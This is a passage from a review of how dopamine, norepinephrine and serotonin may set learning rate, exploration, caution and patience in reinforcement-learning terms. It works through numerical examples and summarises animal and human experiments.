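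This pattern rules out a general increase in appetite for risk. The researchers found that a change in risk preference explained their data less well than a stronger *Pavlovian approach*, an automatic pull towards anything that might bring reward. Jaskir and Frank reproduced the pattern with OpAL* by assuming that L-dopa amplifies the dopamine released when an offer is better than average, as the gain-only offers were. An automatic pull should also make people accept more poor gambles, as long as they offer a possible gain, whereas OpAL* predicts more gambling only when the benefits outweigh the sure thing.

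A follow-up experiment supports the automatic pull. *Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity* (Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) separated a person's general tendency to gamble from a preference that grows with the amount at stake. L-dopa increased only the general tendency. If it had lowered λ, the penalty on variance, large gambles would have gained more appeal than small ones, because doubling every payoff quadruples the variance and therefore the effect of a change in λ. OpAL* has a similar problem. When β is 1, raising ρ by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (G + N) to an option's score, so options with larger benefits and costs gain more. A fixed bonus for gambling fits the result better. The effect is not fully reliable, however, since in some other experiments L-dopa did not change healthy volunteers' risk preferences overall.

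### The computations without the biology

With dopamine removed, each account leaves a rule that a programmer could write.

| Account | Rule | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | δ = r + γV′ − V | The direction and size of each correction |
| Learning backwards | p(reward given cue) = p(cue given reward) × p(reward) / p(cue) | Beliefs about what leads to reward |
| Adaptive learning rate | correction = rate × error, with the rate set separately on each trial | The size of each correction |
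| Time between rewards | α = I / W | How much each reward teaches |
| Average reward | τ = √(C / R̄) | The pace of action |
| Benefits against costs | β[(1 + ρ)G − (1 − ρ)N] | Which option the agent prefers |
| Automatic approach | score + fixed bonus if the gamble offers a gain | How often the agent gambles |

Only the rules for pace, for weighing benefits against costs, and for automatic approach can change behaviour without further learning. The pace rule requires a running average of reward and some freedom over timing, while the approach bonus requires only a way to recognise a gamble that offers a gain. Weighing benefits against costs is more demanding because the agent must have stored the two separately, and most artificial agents that learn values keep a single number for each option. If an agent had recorded only the net scores in the example, 0.5 for the gamble and 0.7 for the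 safe option, there would be no separate benefits and costs for ρ to reweight.

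## Does norepinephrine control exploration or the speed of relearning?

Suppose a rat has learned that the left of two levers usually gives food, and then the left lever stops giving food. To recover, the rat has to try the right lever and lower its estimate of the left one. One theory, which Doya proposed in 2002, is that norepinephrine controls exploration by changing the inverse temperature β, which affects how often the rat tries the lever it rates lower. Another is that norepinephrine controls relearning by changing the learning rate α, which affects how quickly the rat revises its estimates. Recent experiments mostly favour relearning, although some of the evidence for exploration is hard to dismiss.

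### Adaptive gain

The locus coeruleus is the cortex's only source of norepinephrine, although it has only about 16,000 norepinephrine neurons on each side of the human brain. *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) is based on recordings from monkeys performing simple decision tasks, in which these neurons had two patterns of activity. In the phasic mode, they fired a burst when the monkey reached a decision, and the monkey responded accurately. In the tonic mode, their background firing was higher, the bursts disappeared, and the monkey was easily distracted. The monkey was drowsy when background firing was very low, so it performed best at intermediate rates.

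The theory explains these patterns through changes in neurons' gain:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain × input))

With a gain of 1, inputs of +1 and −1 produce activations of 0.73 and 0.27. With a gain of 3, they produce 0.95 and 0.05, so higher gain exaggerates differences. The same function is the softmax rule for two options, with gain in place of β, so more norepinephrine ought to make choices less random.

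Aston-Jones and Cohen argue that norepinephrine's effect depends on timing. A burst of it raises gain just after the brain has reached a decision, when the correct response has the strongest input. Constantly high gain amplifies any input present, including noise. Suppose a neuron triggers a response when its activation passes 0.7. At a gain of 1 it needs an input of 0.85, but at a gain of 3 it needs only 0.28, so a stray input of 0.4 would trigger the response.

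Such responses are errors while the current task is worth doing, but once it isn't, distraction may lead the animal to something better. In Aston-Jones and Cohen's *adaptive gain* theory, two frontal areas, the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, track the task's rewards and drawbacks. While the task is worthwhile, they keep the locus coeruleus in the phasic mode. When the task's value stays low, they shift the locus coeruleus into the tonic mode, and the animal starts to explore.

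A regulator of this kind could be simple. In one simulation, weakening the electrical links between locus coeruleus neurons was enough to raise background firing and shrink the bursts. The simulated animal then responded more slowly and variably and made more false alarms. A later simulation switched modes by changing only the background input to the neurons.

### Surprise beyond the usual noise

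Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed the main alternative in 2005. In their account, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty (known noise) and norepinephrine signals unexpected uncertainty (a change in the world). The brain needs both signals because the same failure can result from either noise or a change.

Suppose the better of two levers gives a reward 90% of the time and the worse one 10%, and a rat initially thinks there is a 5% chance that these rates have just swapped. By Bayes' rule, one failure on the lever that had been better should raise that estimate to 32%, and a second to 81%. If the rates are 60% and 40%, one failure should raise it only to 7%, and it would take eight in a row to raise it above 50%.

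In Yu and Dayan's account, acetylcholine would be higher with the 60% and 40% levers, and norepinephrine would rise only when there were more failures than that level of noise could explain. *Locus coeruleus signals signed visuomotor prediction errors that depend on task context* (Ye, 2026), a conference abstract, describes how the brain might calculate this excess by adding up prediction errors from different sources, such as vision and reward, and subtracting the usual rate of error.

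The two theories make different predictions when a dull task suddenly becomes rewarding. The uncertainty account predicts a rise in norepinephrine because the world has changed. Under adaptive gain, the animal has no reason to leave, so background firing should stay low. The theories also differ when rewards decline as the animal fully expects. Adaptive gain predicts more norepinephrine once the task is no longer worthwhile, but the uncertainty account does not.

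### The best learning rate for a moving target

The link between change and learning speed follows from how to combine an uncertain old estimate with a noisy new observation. Suppose an animal is estimating how much food a lever gives, and the true amount drifts over time. The uncertainty in its old estimate is a variance P, and the drift since then adds a variance D. The animal then observes a new outcome, which differs from the true amount by random noise with variance N.

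The most accurate way to combine the old estimate and the new outcome is to weight each by one over its variance. The weight on the new outcome is the learning rate:

α = (1/N) / (1/N + 1/(P + D)) = (P + D) / (P + D + N)

If P is 1, N is 4 and there is no drift, α is 1/5, or 0.2. With a drift of 5, α is 6/10, or 0.6. An outcome 10 units above the estimate should raise the estimate by 2 units in a static world and by 6 in a drifting one. If the noise N then rises from 4 to 24 while the drift stays at 5, α falls back to 0.2.

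Each observation also reduces the animal's uncertainty, from P + D to (1 − α)(P + D). Without drift, the learning rate in the example falls from 1/5 to 1/6 to 1/7 and keeps falling. A drift of 5 keeps adding uncertainty, so the rate settles at about 0.66. Lee and colleagues use the same formula for artificial agents, with 𝓔 equal to P + D and 𝓐 equal to N.

An animal has to estimate D from outcomes. Researchers call the rate at which reward probabilities change *volatility*. In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues found that people learned faster when these probabilities changed often than when they stayed the same. People adjust their learning rate in the right direction, but the experiment did not show which chemical, if any, controls this adjustment.

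### How fast learning can look like random choice

In a hypothetical task, one lever gives a reward 75% of the time, the other gives one 25% of the time, and the odds never swap. A rat with a learning rate of 1 remembers only the latest outcome, so it repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. In the long run, it chooses the better lever 75% of the time. A second rat that knows the value of both levers exactly but chooses with a β of 2.2 also picks the better lever 75% of the time.

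An experimenter could not tell these rats apart by counting correct choices, but could by looking at the order of the choices. After a reward from the better lever, the fast learner always stays, while the random chooser leaves a quarter of the time. Even with the order of choices, fitting a model may not fully separate α from β. The effect of a surprising outcome on the next choice depends on α multiplied by β, so a rat with α = 0.2 and β = 5 reacts as strongly as one with α = 0.5 and β = 2, and the two differ mainly in how long the effect lasts.

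This problem affects one of the best-known tests of adaptive gain. In 2017, Gary Kane and colleagues raised locus coeruleus activity in rats foraging from patches whose rewards gradually ran down. The rats left patches earlier than was best, which looks like too much exploration. *Noradrenergic alpha-2a Receptor Stimulation Enhances Prediction Error Signaling in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, a study of a drug that acts on norepinephrine receptors, offers another explanation, which is that the rats may have updated their estimates of the patch too quickly.

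Suppose a rat values its patch at 8 and expects 5 elsewhere, and one harvest yields only 3. With a learning rate (α) of 0.2, its estimate falls to 7 and it stays. With a learning rate of 0.7, the estimate falls to 4.5 and it leaves. Random choice would also shorten visits, because one random decision to leave ends a visit, while one to stay extends it by only a single harvest. Leaving early is therefore consistent with either theory.

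Researchers often use pupil size to study norepinephrine in people, since pupils tend to widen when the locus coeruleus is more active. However, pupil size cannot easily separate the theories either. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* (Cook, Swart and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that link it to uncertainty, learning rates and prediction errors, which are the quantities the theories need to distinguish. Liu (2017) describes a hypothesis that tonic firing sets the pupil's baseline size and phasic firing its brief responses. If so, a single measure of width would mix the two. Pupils also respond to light and mental effort. Above all, a pupil measurement cannot show where in the brain norepinephrine was released, or whether it caused the behaviour. To test that, experimenters have to change norepinephrine directly.

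### Rats that stop using what they learn

The strongest evidence that norepinephrine can make choices random comes from *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014). Rats chose between two ports while a computer opponent tried to predict each choice from their past behaviour. A rat received a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so random choices would succeed half the time. Against a weak opponent, some rats won up to 60% of the time, which suggests they had learned to outguess it. Against the strongest opponent, which used machine learning, the rats' choices became nearly random, and switching off the anterior cingulate cortex did not change their behaviour.

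The researchers then changed the game, without signaling this to the rats, so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. Choosing at random would earn a reward on about 16% of trials, and repeating the sequence perfectly would earn one on 33%. Rats that had faced a medium-strength opponent found the pattern within three sessions, but rats that had faced the strongest one did not.

Tervo and colleagues tested the role of norepinephrine using chemogenetics, in which neurons are given an artificial receptor that responds to an otherwise inactive drug. They put the receptor in locus coeruleus neurons and could then strengthen or silence the norepinephrine input to the anterior cingulate by delivering the drug there. Each treated group had five rats.

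| Previous opponent | Norepinephrine input | Reward rate in third session |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Normal | 23.8% |
| Medium | Strengthened | 12.7% |
| Strongest | Normal | 14.5% |
| Strongest | Silenced | 22.2% |

Strengthening the norepinephrine input prevented rats from learning the pattern, though they later learned a new one normally without the drug. Silencing the input restored learning in rats that had stopped paying attention to results, but silencing dopamine input to the same area did not. Extra norepinephrine also disrupted rats' use of a pattern they already knew. In three expert rats, stimulation reduced the reward rate from 25.3% to 18.9%. Against the medium opponent, where unpredictable choices earn more rewards, stimulation raised the reward rate from 41.4% to 48.3%.

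These results fit the idea that high norepinephrine promotes exploration. They contradict the simplest version of the uncertainty account, in which more norepinephrine always means faster learning, but they are compatible with a more careful version. Tervo and colleagues suggest that norepinephrine makes animals stop relying on a model of the world that no longer works. After a natural change in the rules, a short signal could make the animal discard the old model and let it build a new one. The artificial signal lasted much longer, so the rats may have kept discarding new models before they could confirm them. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a direct increase in the randomness of behaviour.

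### Silencing norepinephrine after the rules change

A *reversal* task is better for separating the theories. The animal learns which option is rewarded more often, the options swap, and the experimenter measures how quickly it adapts. In *Orbitofrontal noradrenaline supports adaptive learning-rate adjustment in probabilistic reversal learning* (Plat, Chevallier and colleagues, 2026), rats chose between two levers whose reward probabilities regularly swapped. The rats learned faster when rewards were reliable than when they were noisy. A model that adjusted its learning rate using estimates of noise and volatility explained their choices better than models with a fixed rate. Norepinephrine in the orbitofrontal cortex followed the model's estimate of volatility from trial to trial, falling in stable periods and rising immediately after a reversal.

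The researchers then removed the link between volatility and learning rate from the model to predict what would happen without norepinephrine. According to IGF's *how the brain tunes its learning rate under uncertainty*, an account from one of the institutes involved, the altered model kept choosing the old lever for longer after a reversal. It performed normally in stable periods and when rewards contained no randomness. Silencing the norepinephrine pathway to the orbitofrontal cortex in rats produced the same pattern.

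The formula for α can explain why performance was normal without randomness. If N is 0, the learning rate is 1 regardless of drift, so a rat that knows outcomes are reliable can change its mind after a single failure without a volatility signal. Adaptive gain gives no obvious reason for this exception, because a reversal reduces the old lever's value just as sharply when rewards are reliable. The normal performance in stable periods also counts against the idea that this pathway continuously sets β, since changing β should affect choices there too.

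This is the best evidence for the uncertainty account, but it concerns a single pathway in rats. Nobody has yet demonstrated the mechanism in humans, according to *How does the brain adapt to uncertainty?*, the announcement of the study by the French research agency CNRS.

Alessandro Piccin and several of the same researchers studied the pathway in another 2026 experiment. According to a summary from their institute in Bordeaux, INCIA's *Alessandro Piccin et al. in Cell Reports*, unexpected rewards triggered brief bursts of norepinephrine in the orbitofrontal cortex. Larger bursts predicted faster adjustment to a new rule, and disrupting the pathway delayed adjustment. Adaptive gain theory associates bursts with continuing the current task, and switching with disappointing rewards, so it does not readily explain why a burst after an unexpected reward should help a rat switch.

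Stimulating the locus coeruleus can also speed up relearning. In *GluN2A Enables Noradrenergic Control of Prefrontal Oscillations and Cognitive Flexibility*, Hosseini, Evans-Martin and colleagues (2026) trained mice to find a sugar pellet in one arm of a T-shaped maze, then moved the pellet to the other arm. They used light to control locus coeruleus neurons that connect to the medial prefrontal cortex. Normal mice relearned the location in an average of 3.4 ten-trial sessions without stimulation, 2.1 with bursts of stimulation, and 5.1 when the light silenced the neurons.

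Each group had only about eight mice. The light came on during their second reversal, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it cannot explain why silencing made the mice slower. The timing of the light is harder to reconcile with the idea that norepinephrine only changes the learning rate. The light came on while the mouse waited in the start box and went off before the door opened, so it preceded both the choice and the reward. It may have helped the mouse process the previous outcome, or it may have prepared the mouse to try the other arm.

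In *Locus coeruleus modulation of prefrontal dynamics during attentional switching in mice*, Nigro, Tortorelli and colleagues also found that silencing either the locus coeruleus or its connections in the medial prefrontal cortex impaired switching between rules. Both theories predict this impairment, because an animal that explores less will also take longer to discover a new rule.

Other experiments suggest that neither theory is complete. Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025), in *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning*, used the drug clonidine to suppress the locus coeruleus in two tasks in which animals received less reward than they expected. In one, two cues that had each predicted a reward appeared together, and the animals received one reward instead of two. Clonidine impaired learning in this task. In the other, the pair of cues led to no reward, and clonidine made no difference,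 either while the animals unlearned the association or in a later test. If norepinephrine controlled the speed of learning in general, clonidine should have affected both tasks.

There is also evidence against the prediction that high locus coeruleus activity makes behaviour more erratic. *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026) reports an experiment in which rats had to balance speed against accuracy. When their locus coeruleus was chemogenetically activated, the rats took longer to respond and made fewer errors. The paper concludes that norepinephrine raised the amount of evidence the rats required before they committed to a choice. This is a change to action, but it made the rats more cautious, not more random. Since chemogenetic activation is prolonged, one might have expected it to resemble the tonic mode and produce more false alarms.

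### What drugs do to people's choices

In people, researchers usually have to use drugs that affect the whole brain. Cook and colleagues gave 102 volunteers methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin) on one day and a placebo on another. The volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green box to win points. In stable phases, each colour's chance of winning stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials, while in volatile phases it reversed every 10 to 30 trials. The researchers estimated the volunteers' learning rates from their choices and calculated the best rates for the task.

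| | Learning rate in stable phases | Learning rate in volatile phases |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.299 | 0.353 |
| Best for this task | 0.16 | 0.21 |

On placebo, the volunteers learned too fast in both phases, and at the same speed. On methylphenidate, they learned faster in volatile phases than in stable ones. The drug did not significantly change β, which averaged 3.35 on methylphenidate and 3.09 on placebo. These results favour relearning over exploration. If more norepinephrine simply raised α, people should have learned faster in both phases, so the results also suggest that the effect depends on how much the norepinephrine signal changes with circumstances, not simply on how much norepinephrine is present.

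However, methylphenidate increases dopamine as well as norepinephrine, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible. The effect was also limited. A coloured frame advised the volunteers which box to choose, and the reliability of this advice changed over time too. The drug did not significantly affect how they learned about the advice, and their overall accuracy was 69% with or without the drug.

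Drugs that act more selectively on norepinephrine give a confusing picture:

- Atomoxetine slows the removal of norepinephrine from the gaps between neurons. In people with Parkinson's disease, *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning* (2025) found that a single 40 mg dose raised β, making choices less random. The task's reward probabilities were fixed, so there was little reason to keep exploring.
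- Reboxetine works in a similar way. Marieke Jepma and colleagues (2010) expected it to change how much healthy volunteers explored, but found no effect.
- Propranolol blocks one family of norepinephrine receptors. Magda Dubois and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced a specific kind of exploration, in which people pick an option without regard to its value.

The propranolol result supports a link between norepinephrine and random choice. The atomoxetine result is evidence against that link if the drug simply increases norepinephrine. That may be wrong, because locus coeruleus neurons have receptors for norepinephrine that reduce their firing when its level rises. Cook and colleagues suggest that methylphenidate may therefore lower background firing and shift the locus coeruleus towards the phasic mode, even as it increases norepinephrine elsewhere. The same could be true of atomoxetine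 and reboxetine. If so, adaptive gain could explain why atomoxetine made people exploit more, and a null result such as Jepma's could reflect two opposing effects. Because the theory can explain a drug effect in either direction, these studies give it little support and carry less weight than experiments that control particular neurons.

### Different neurons for learning and disengaging

In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026) traced 132 individual neurons in mice and found that most sent their connections mainly to one part of the nervous system. Neurons near the top of the locus coeruleus tended to connect to the cortex and other forebrain areas, and those near the bottom to the brainstem and spinal cord. These results show that both theories were too simple in originally treating norepinephrine as one signal sent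 throughout the brain.

The researchers also recorded 241 neurons as mice chose between two water spouts with changing reward probabilities. Nearly all the neurons fired more after the signal to choose. Those near the top were more active when a mouse switched spouts, and those that connected to the cortex responded to reward prediction error. Neurons near the bottom had higher background firing just before a mouse ignored the signal.

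The high background firing before ignored trials resembles the disengagement described by adaptive gain theory, while the activity of cortex-projecting neurons looks more like a learning signal. Each theory may therefore be right about a different group of neurons. But recordings alone do not show that either group caused the behaviour.

The recordings also raise a problem for the uncertainty account. A signal that the world has changed should rise after any large surprise, good or bad, but the neurons that connect to the cortex fired more when outcomes were better than expected. Some other neurons responded to missing rewards, regardless of what the mouse had expected. The brain could combine the two responses into a general measure of surprise, but the experiment did not test this.

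A single burst might also support both the current task and later learning. Breton-Provencher, Drummond and colleagues (2022) trained mice to detect sounds of varying loudness and silenced the locus coeruleus at different times. They found that its activity helped the mice perform the task, which is consistent with adaptive gain theory, and also helped them improve after feedback.

Overall, the evidence favours the uncertainty account for norepinephrine that reaches the frontal cortex after the rules change. Only that account predicted when silencing would have an effect in Plat and colleagues' experiment. Exploration better describes what happens when norepinephrine stays high in the anterior cingulate, as it did in Tervo's rats. None of these experiments tested the other half of Yu and Dayan's proposal, that acetylcholine signals known noise.

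The better-supported theory, that norepinephrine controls the speed of relearning, is useful for an artificial agent mainly during training. An agent using it would compare recent prediction errors with their usual size and raise its learning rate, α, when they were unexpectedly large. Under adaptive gain theory, the agent would track whether its current task was still yielding reward and, if not, lower β to explore more. This second rule could work in an agent that chooses by softmax even when its weights are frozen, and even if the theory describes poorly what most norepinephrine does in the brain.

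## Does serotonin control patience, caution or learning?

In Doya's scheme, serotonin controls the discount factor γ, so more serotonin should make an animal more patient. Other researchers have linked serotonin to almost every other quantity in reinforcement learning. *Temporal derivative computation in the dorsal raphe network* lists reward, value, prediction error and learning rate, "with varying degrees of experimental support". Serotonin would also be a regulator in two of the rival theories. In one, it makes an animal cautious by opposing dopamine, and in the other it changes how fast the animal learns. Most of the experiments record or stimulate neurons in the dorsal raphe, the brainstem nucleus that supplies most of the striatum's serotonin.

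### An opponent to dopamine

In 2002, Nathaniel Daw, Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed that serotonin and dopamine have opposing roles. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so they have little room to signal a very bad outcome by firing less. Serotonin could fill this gap by rising after bad outcomes.

Their model has no discount factor. Instead, the agent subtracts the average reward per step, r̄, from each reward it receives:

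δ = r − r̄ + V′ − V

Suppose rewards average 0.5 per step. An unexpected reward of 2 that leaves the agent's prospects unchanged (V′ = V) gives an error of 1.5. If the average rises to 2, the same reward gives an error of 0. In the model, bursts of dopamine signal the error, δ, and the background level of serotonin signals the average reward, r̄, so higher background serotonin goes with a smaller dopamine response to the same reward. For punishment the roles swap, with background dopamine signaling the average rate of punishment and bursts of serotonin signaling errors in predicting it. Daw and colleagues presented the idea about serotonin bursts as speculation. Five years later, Daw and Dayan co-wrote Niv's theory of pace, in which background dopamine signals average reward instead of average punishment.

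Testing whether dopamine and serotonin oppose each other requires controlling both in the same animal. Daniel Cardozo Pinto and colleagues bred mice that allowed this and published their results in *Nature* in 2025. *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning* (Weiler) describes teaching the mice that a tone and a flashing light came before a sweet reward. When the reward arrived, dopamine rose and serotonin fell in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum.

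The researchers then used light to blunt these responses. According to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*, blunting one response weakened the mice's performance, and blunting both prevented them from learning. Mice also preferred a corner where the light both raised dopamine and lowered serotonin over corners where it did only one. However, blunting both responses also made mice drink less sugar water, so they may have learned less because they found the reward less pleasant.

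Dayan told The Transmitter that the work "partially recapitulates" the 2002 proposal. Robert Malenka, who led the study, doubts that it reveals a general principle. In the lateral habenula, another brain region, serotonin prevents bursts of activity that would otherwise suppress dopamine neurons, so it should increase dopamine activity there.

A later experiment suggests how dopamine and serotonin oppose each other. Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons*, applied each chemical to slices of mouse nucleus accumbens. Serotonin excited the D2 cells, which dopamine quiets, and had no significant effect on D1 cells. They then disabled one type of serotonin receptor in living mice and gave them a small dose of cocaine, which releases both chemicals. Mice without the receptor on D2 cells formed a stronger preference for the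 place where they had received cocaine, while removing it from D1 cells made no difference.

### From opposition to caution

In Jaskir and Frank's OpAL* model, D2 cells store the costs of each action, so a chemical that excites them should make costs count for more. Suppose serotonin increases the weight on costs by half while dopamine stays balanced. The gamble in the earlier example, with benefits of 3 and costs of 2.5, would then score 3 − 1.5 × 2.5 = −0.75. The safe option, with benefits of 1.5 and costs of 0.8, would score 0.3. The agent would gamble 26% of the time instead of 45%. This prediction extends the model, and the cocaine experiment did not test it because the mice never chose between a risky option and a safe one.

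Pragathi Balasubramani and colleagues (2014) built a model in which serotonin affects risk directly:

score = Q − κ × sign(Q) × √h

Q is the average outcome, h is the variance of the outcomes, and κ represents serotonin. Sign(Q) is +1 when the average outcome is a gain and −1 when it is a loss. For an even chance of 0 or 12, Q and √h are both 6, so the gamble scores 6 − 6κ. The agent prefers a sure 5 to the gamble if κ is above 1/6. If the same amounts are losses, the gamble scores −6 + 6κ, and above the same threshold the agent prefers it to a sure loss of 5. More serotonin would therefore make the agent more cautious about gains and bolder about losses.

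The model reproduces the result of an experiment by Arwen Long and colleagues (2009), who used a special diet to lower serotonin in three macaques. The monkeys then chose the safe option less often when gambling for drinks. This fits a smaller κ, but also a smaller weight on costs. Three monkeys are too few to show how strong the effect is.

### Serotonin also responds to reward

*The Role of Serotonin in the Regulation of Patience and Impulsivity* (Miyazaki, Miyazaki and Doya, 2012) reports that serotonin neurons in rats raised their background firing while the animals waited for food or water. This suggests that serotonin doesn't simply signal punishment, since its neurons should then be quiet when an animal expects something good. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* (Spring and Nautiyal, 2024) found that serotonin release in part of the upper striatum also tracks how valuable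 a reward is in mice.

Animals will also work to activate these neurons, though the evidence for this is less consistent. In *The Role of Dorsal Raphe Serotonin Neurons*, mice poked their noses into a port more often when doing so activated their own serotonin neurons. *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement* found the effect in one genetic line of mice but not in another, and notes that earlier studies disagree about both lines. Some of the rewarding effect may come from dopamine neurons that the serotonin neurons excite.

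In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) compared the effects of L-dopa and citalopram, a drug that slows the removal of serotonin, in people. The two drugs affected learning from reward and punishment differently, but not in opposite ways.

*Serotonin predictively encodes value* (Harkin, Grossman et al., 2023) tests the opponent model against seven findings from recordings of serotonin neurons. The model correctly predicts that background firing follows the rate of reward and that punishments activate the neurons, but it fails on the other five findings, including the bursts that follow a cue for reward. The recordings rule out serotonin as a plain punishment signal, though it could still oppose dopamine in particular places, such as the nucleus accumbens.

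### Waiting for food that may not come

If serotonin raises the discount factor γ, it could shift a choice from a smaller, sooner reward to a larger, later one, such as from 5 units of food in one step to 10 units in five steps.

| Discount factor γ | Worth of 5 in one step | Worth of 10 in five steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.9 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 | Take the 5 |

Stimulating serotonin neurons should therefore make animals wait longer.

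Doya's laboratory tested this prediction. In 2014, its researchers found that when they activated serotonin neurons in mice with light, the mice waited about 30% longer for food before giving up. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018), in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, then varied what the mice could expect. A mouse had to hold its nose in a port for three seconds to receive food. On some trials no food came, and the researchers measured how long the mouse waited.

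| Chance of food | Food pellets | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 6.95 seconds | 7.89 seconds |
| 75% | 2 | 7.84 seconds | 8.89 seconds |
| 50% | 1 | 6.04 seconds | 6.19 seconds |
| 50% | 3 | 6.60 seconds | 6.85 seconds |
| 25% | 1 | 5.69 seconds | 5.67 seconds |
| 25% | 3 | 6.20 seconds | 6.19 seconds |

Stimulation clearly lengthened waiting only when food was likely. The tests with a 50% chance of food involved three mice, so they could have missed a small effect, but the tests with a 25% chance involved six.

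A change in γ cannot explain this pattern. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 makes a reward five steps away worth 3.5 times as much, whether the chance of getting it is 75% or 25%. One pellet at 75% and three pellets at 25% have the same average payoff, so a higher γ should have increased waiting equally in both cases. The pattern is also evidence against the idea that stimulation merely makes mice sluggish, since a sluggish mouse should wait longer at any probability.

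Stimulation had a larger effect when the timing of the food was uncertain. With a 75% chance of food and a fixed delay of six seconds, stimulation lengthened waiting by 12%. When the delay varied randomly between 2, 6 and 10 seconds, the increase was 34%, from 13.5 to 18.1 seconds. With a fixed delay of ten seconds, the increase was only about 11%, so the longer delay did not cause the larger effect.

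Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that serotonin raises an animal's confidence that the reward will come. As time passes without food, a mouse should become less confident. By Bayes' rule, the odds that food is still coming equal the original odds multiplied by the chance that food on its way would have taken this long. If the chance of food is 75%, the original odds are 3 to 1. Suppose stimulation doubles them to 6 to 1, and the mouse gives up when the odds fall below a fixed level. If the mouse knows the timing well, the chance of such a long delay might halve every second, so doubling the original odds makes the mouse wait one second longer. If the timing is uncertain, the chance might halve every four seconds, so the same doubling adds four seconds.

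This simplified version explains the effect of timing but only part of the effect of probability, because doubling the odds should also add waiting time when the chance of food is 25%. The account works only if stimulation raises confidence much more when the animal already has good reason to expect food.

The effect also depends on where in the brain the serotonin arrives. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2020), in *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, stimulated the ends of serotonin neurons in separate areas. Stimulation in the orbitofrontal cortex promoted waiting nearly as much as stimulating the dorsal raphe. In the medial prefrontal cortex, it promoted waiting only when the timing of the reward was uncertain, and in the nucleus accumbens it had no effect on waiting. Serotonin therefore seems to promote waiting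 through areas other than the nucleus accumbens, where Cardozo Pinto's team found that it opposes dopamine.

Stimulating serotonin neurons can also make animals work less for reward. *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons inhibit operant responding for reward* (Browne, Abela and colleagues, 2018) traced this effect to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain source of dopamine, rather than to the nucleus accumbens. A mouse that presses a lever less during stimulation might look patient or unmotivated, depending on whether the task rewards waiting or effort.

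### Learning that shows only after a pause

*An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed an experiment that had seemed to show no effect of serotonin on choice. Mice chose between two ports, one with a 40% chance of supplying water on each trial and the other with a 10% chance. The ports swapped every 50 to 150 trials. In each block of trials, one port was also paired with one second of light that activated serotonin neurons. The mice did not come to prefer that port, which suggests that the stimulation was not itself rewarding.

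The mice started each trial themselves, so the gaps between trials varied. After gaps shorter than about seven seconds, they mostly repeated their last choice if it had been rewarded and switched if it had not. After longer gaps, their choices reflected rewards over dozens of earlier trials. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that the mice relied on working memory after short gaps and on gradually learned values after longer ones.

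This difference can hide a change in learning rate. Suppose a mouse values the left port at 0.4 and then receives a reward of 1 there. A learning rate of 0.02 raises its estimate to 0.412, and a rate of 0.04 raises it to 0.424. If the mouse starts the next trial at once, it will probably go left in either case because it was just rewarded there. The difference in value can affect its choice only when the mouse relies on its longer reward history.

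The researchers fitted a model with separate learning rates for trials with and without stimulation. Stimulation raised the learning rate, and this effect disappeared when they shuffled the labels marking which trials had stimulation. The model fitted the data better than alternatives in which stimulation acted as a reward or made the water more rewarding. They assumed that stimulation affected learning on every trial, although the effect appeared only in choices made after long gaps.

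However, only four mice received effective stimulation. Without it, they learned more slowly than ordinary mice, and stimulation brought them up to a similar rate. Stimulation may have corrected a deficit that the genetic changes or repeated stimulation had caused, so the experiment does not show that extra serotonin would speed up learning in a normal animal.

In *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty* (2022), Cooper Grossman, Bilal Bari and Jeremiah Cohen argued more broadly that serotonin helps match the learning rate to circumstances, so more serotonin need not always mean faster learning. They recorded from serotonin neurons while mice searched for water in a task where the odds of finding it kept changing. Firing tracked both expected and unexpected uncertainty, which should push the learning rate in opposite directions. When they temporarily inhibited the neurons,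 the mice's learning changed in much the same way as in a model that could no longer adjust its learning rate.

The recordings now look less convincing, partly because of later work by Grossman and Cohen themselves. Rewards that come 20% of the time are exactly as noisy as rewards that come 80% of the time, and rewards that come 50% of the time are noisier than either. Neurons that signal noise should therefore be most active at 50%, while neurons that signal value should become steadily more active as rewards become more likely. Harkin, Grossman, Cohen and others re-examined 37 neurons from a related task in which water followed a smell, and found that firing followed average reward better than it followed noise. In 26 of 28 sessions, the earlier measure of expected uncertainty was itself more closely related to the probability of reward than to noise. This undermines the claim that the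 neurons signal uncertainty, but not the finding that inhibiting them changed learning.

### Value and how fast it is changing

Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, propose that serotonin neurons signal the value of an animal's situation mixed with how fast that value is changing. The mixture arises because these neurons adapt strongly, meaning that recent firing makes them less likely to fire again. The 2023 version of the paper gives the rule:

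firing = (1 + A)V − Au, or 0 if this is negative

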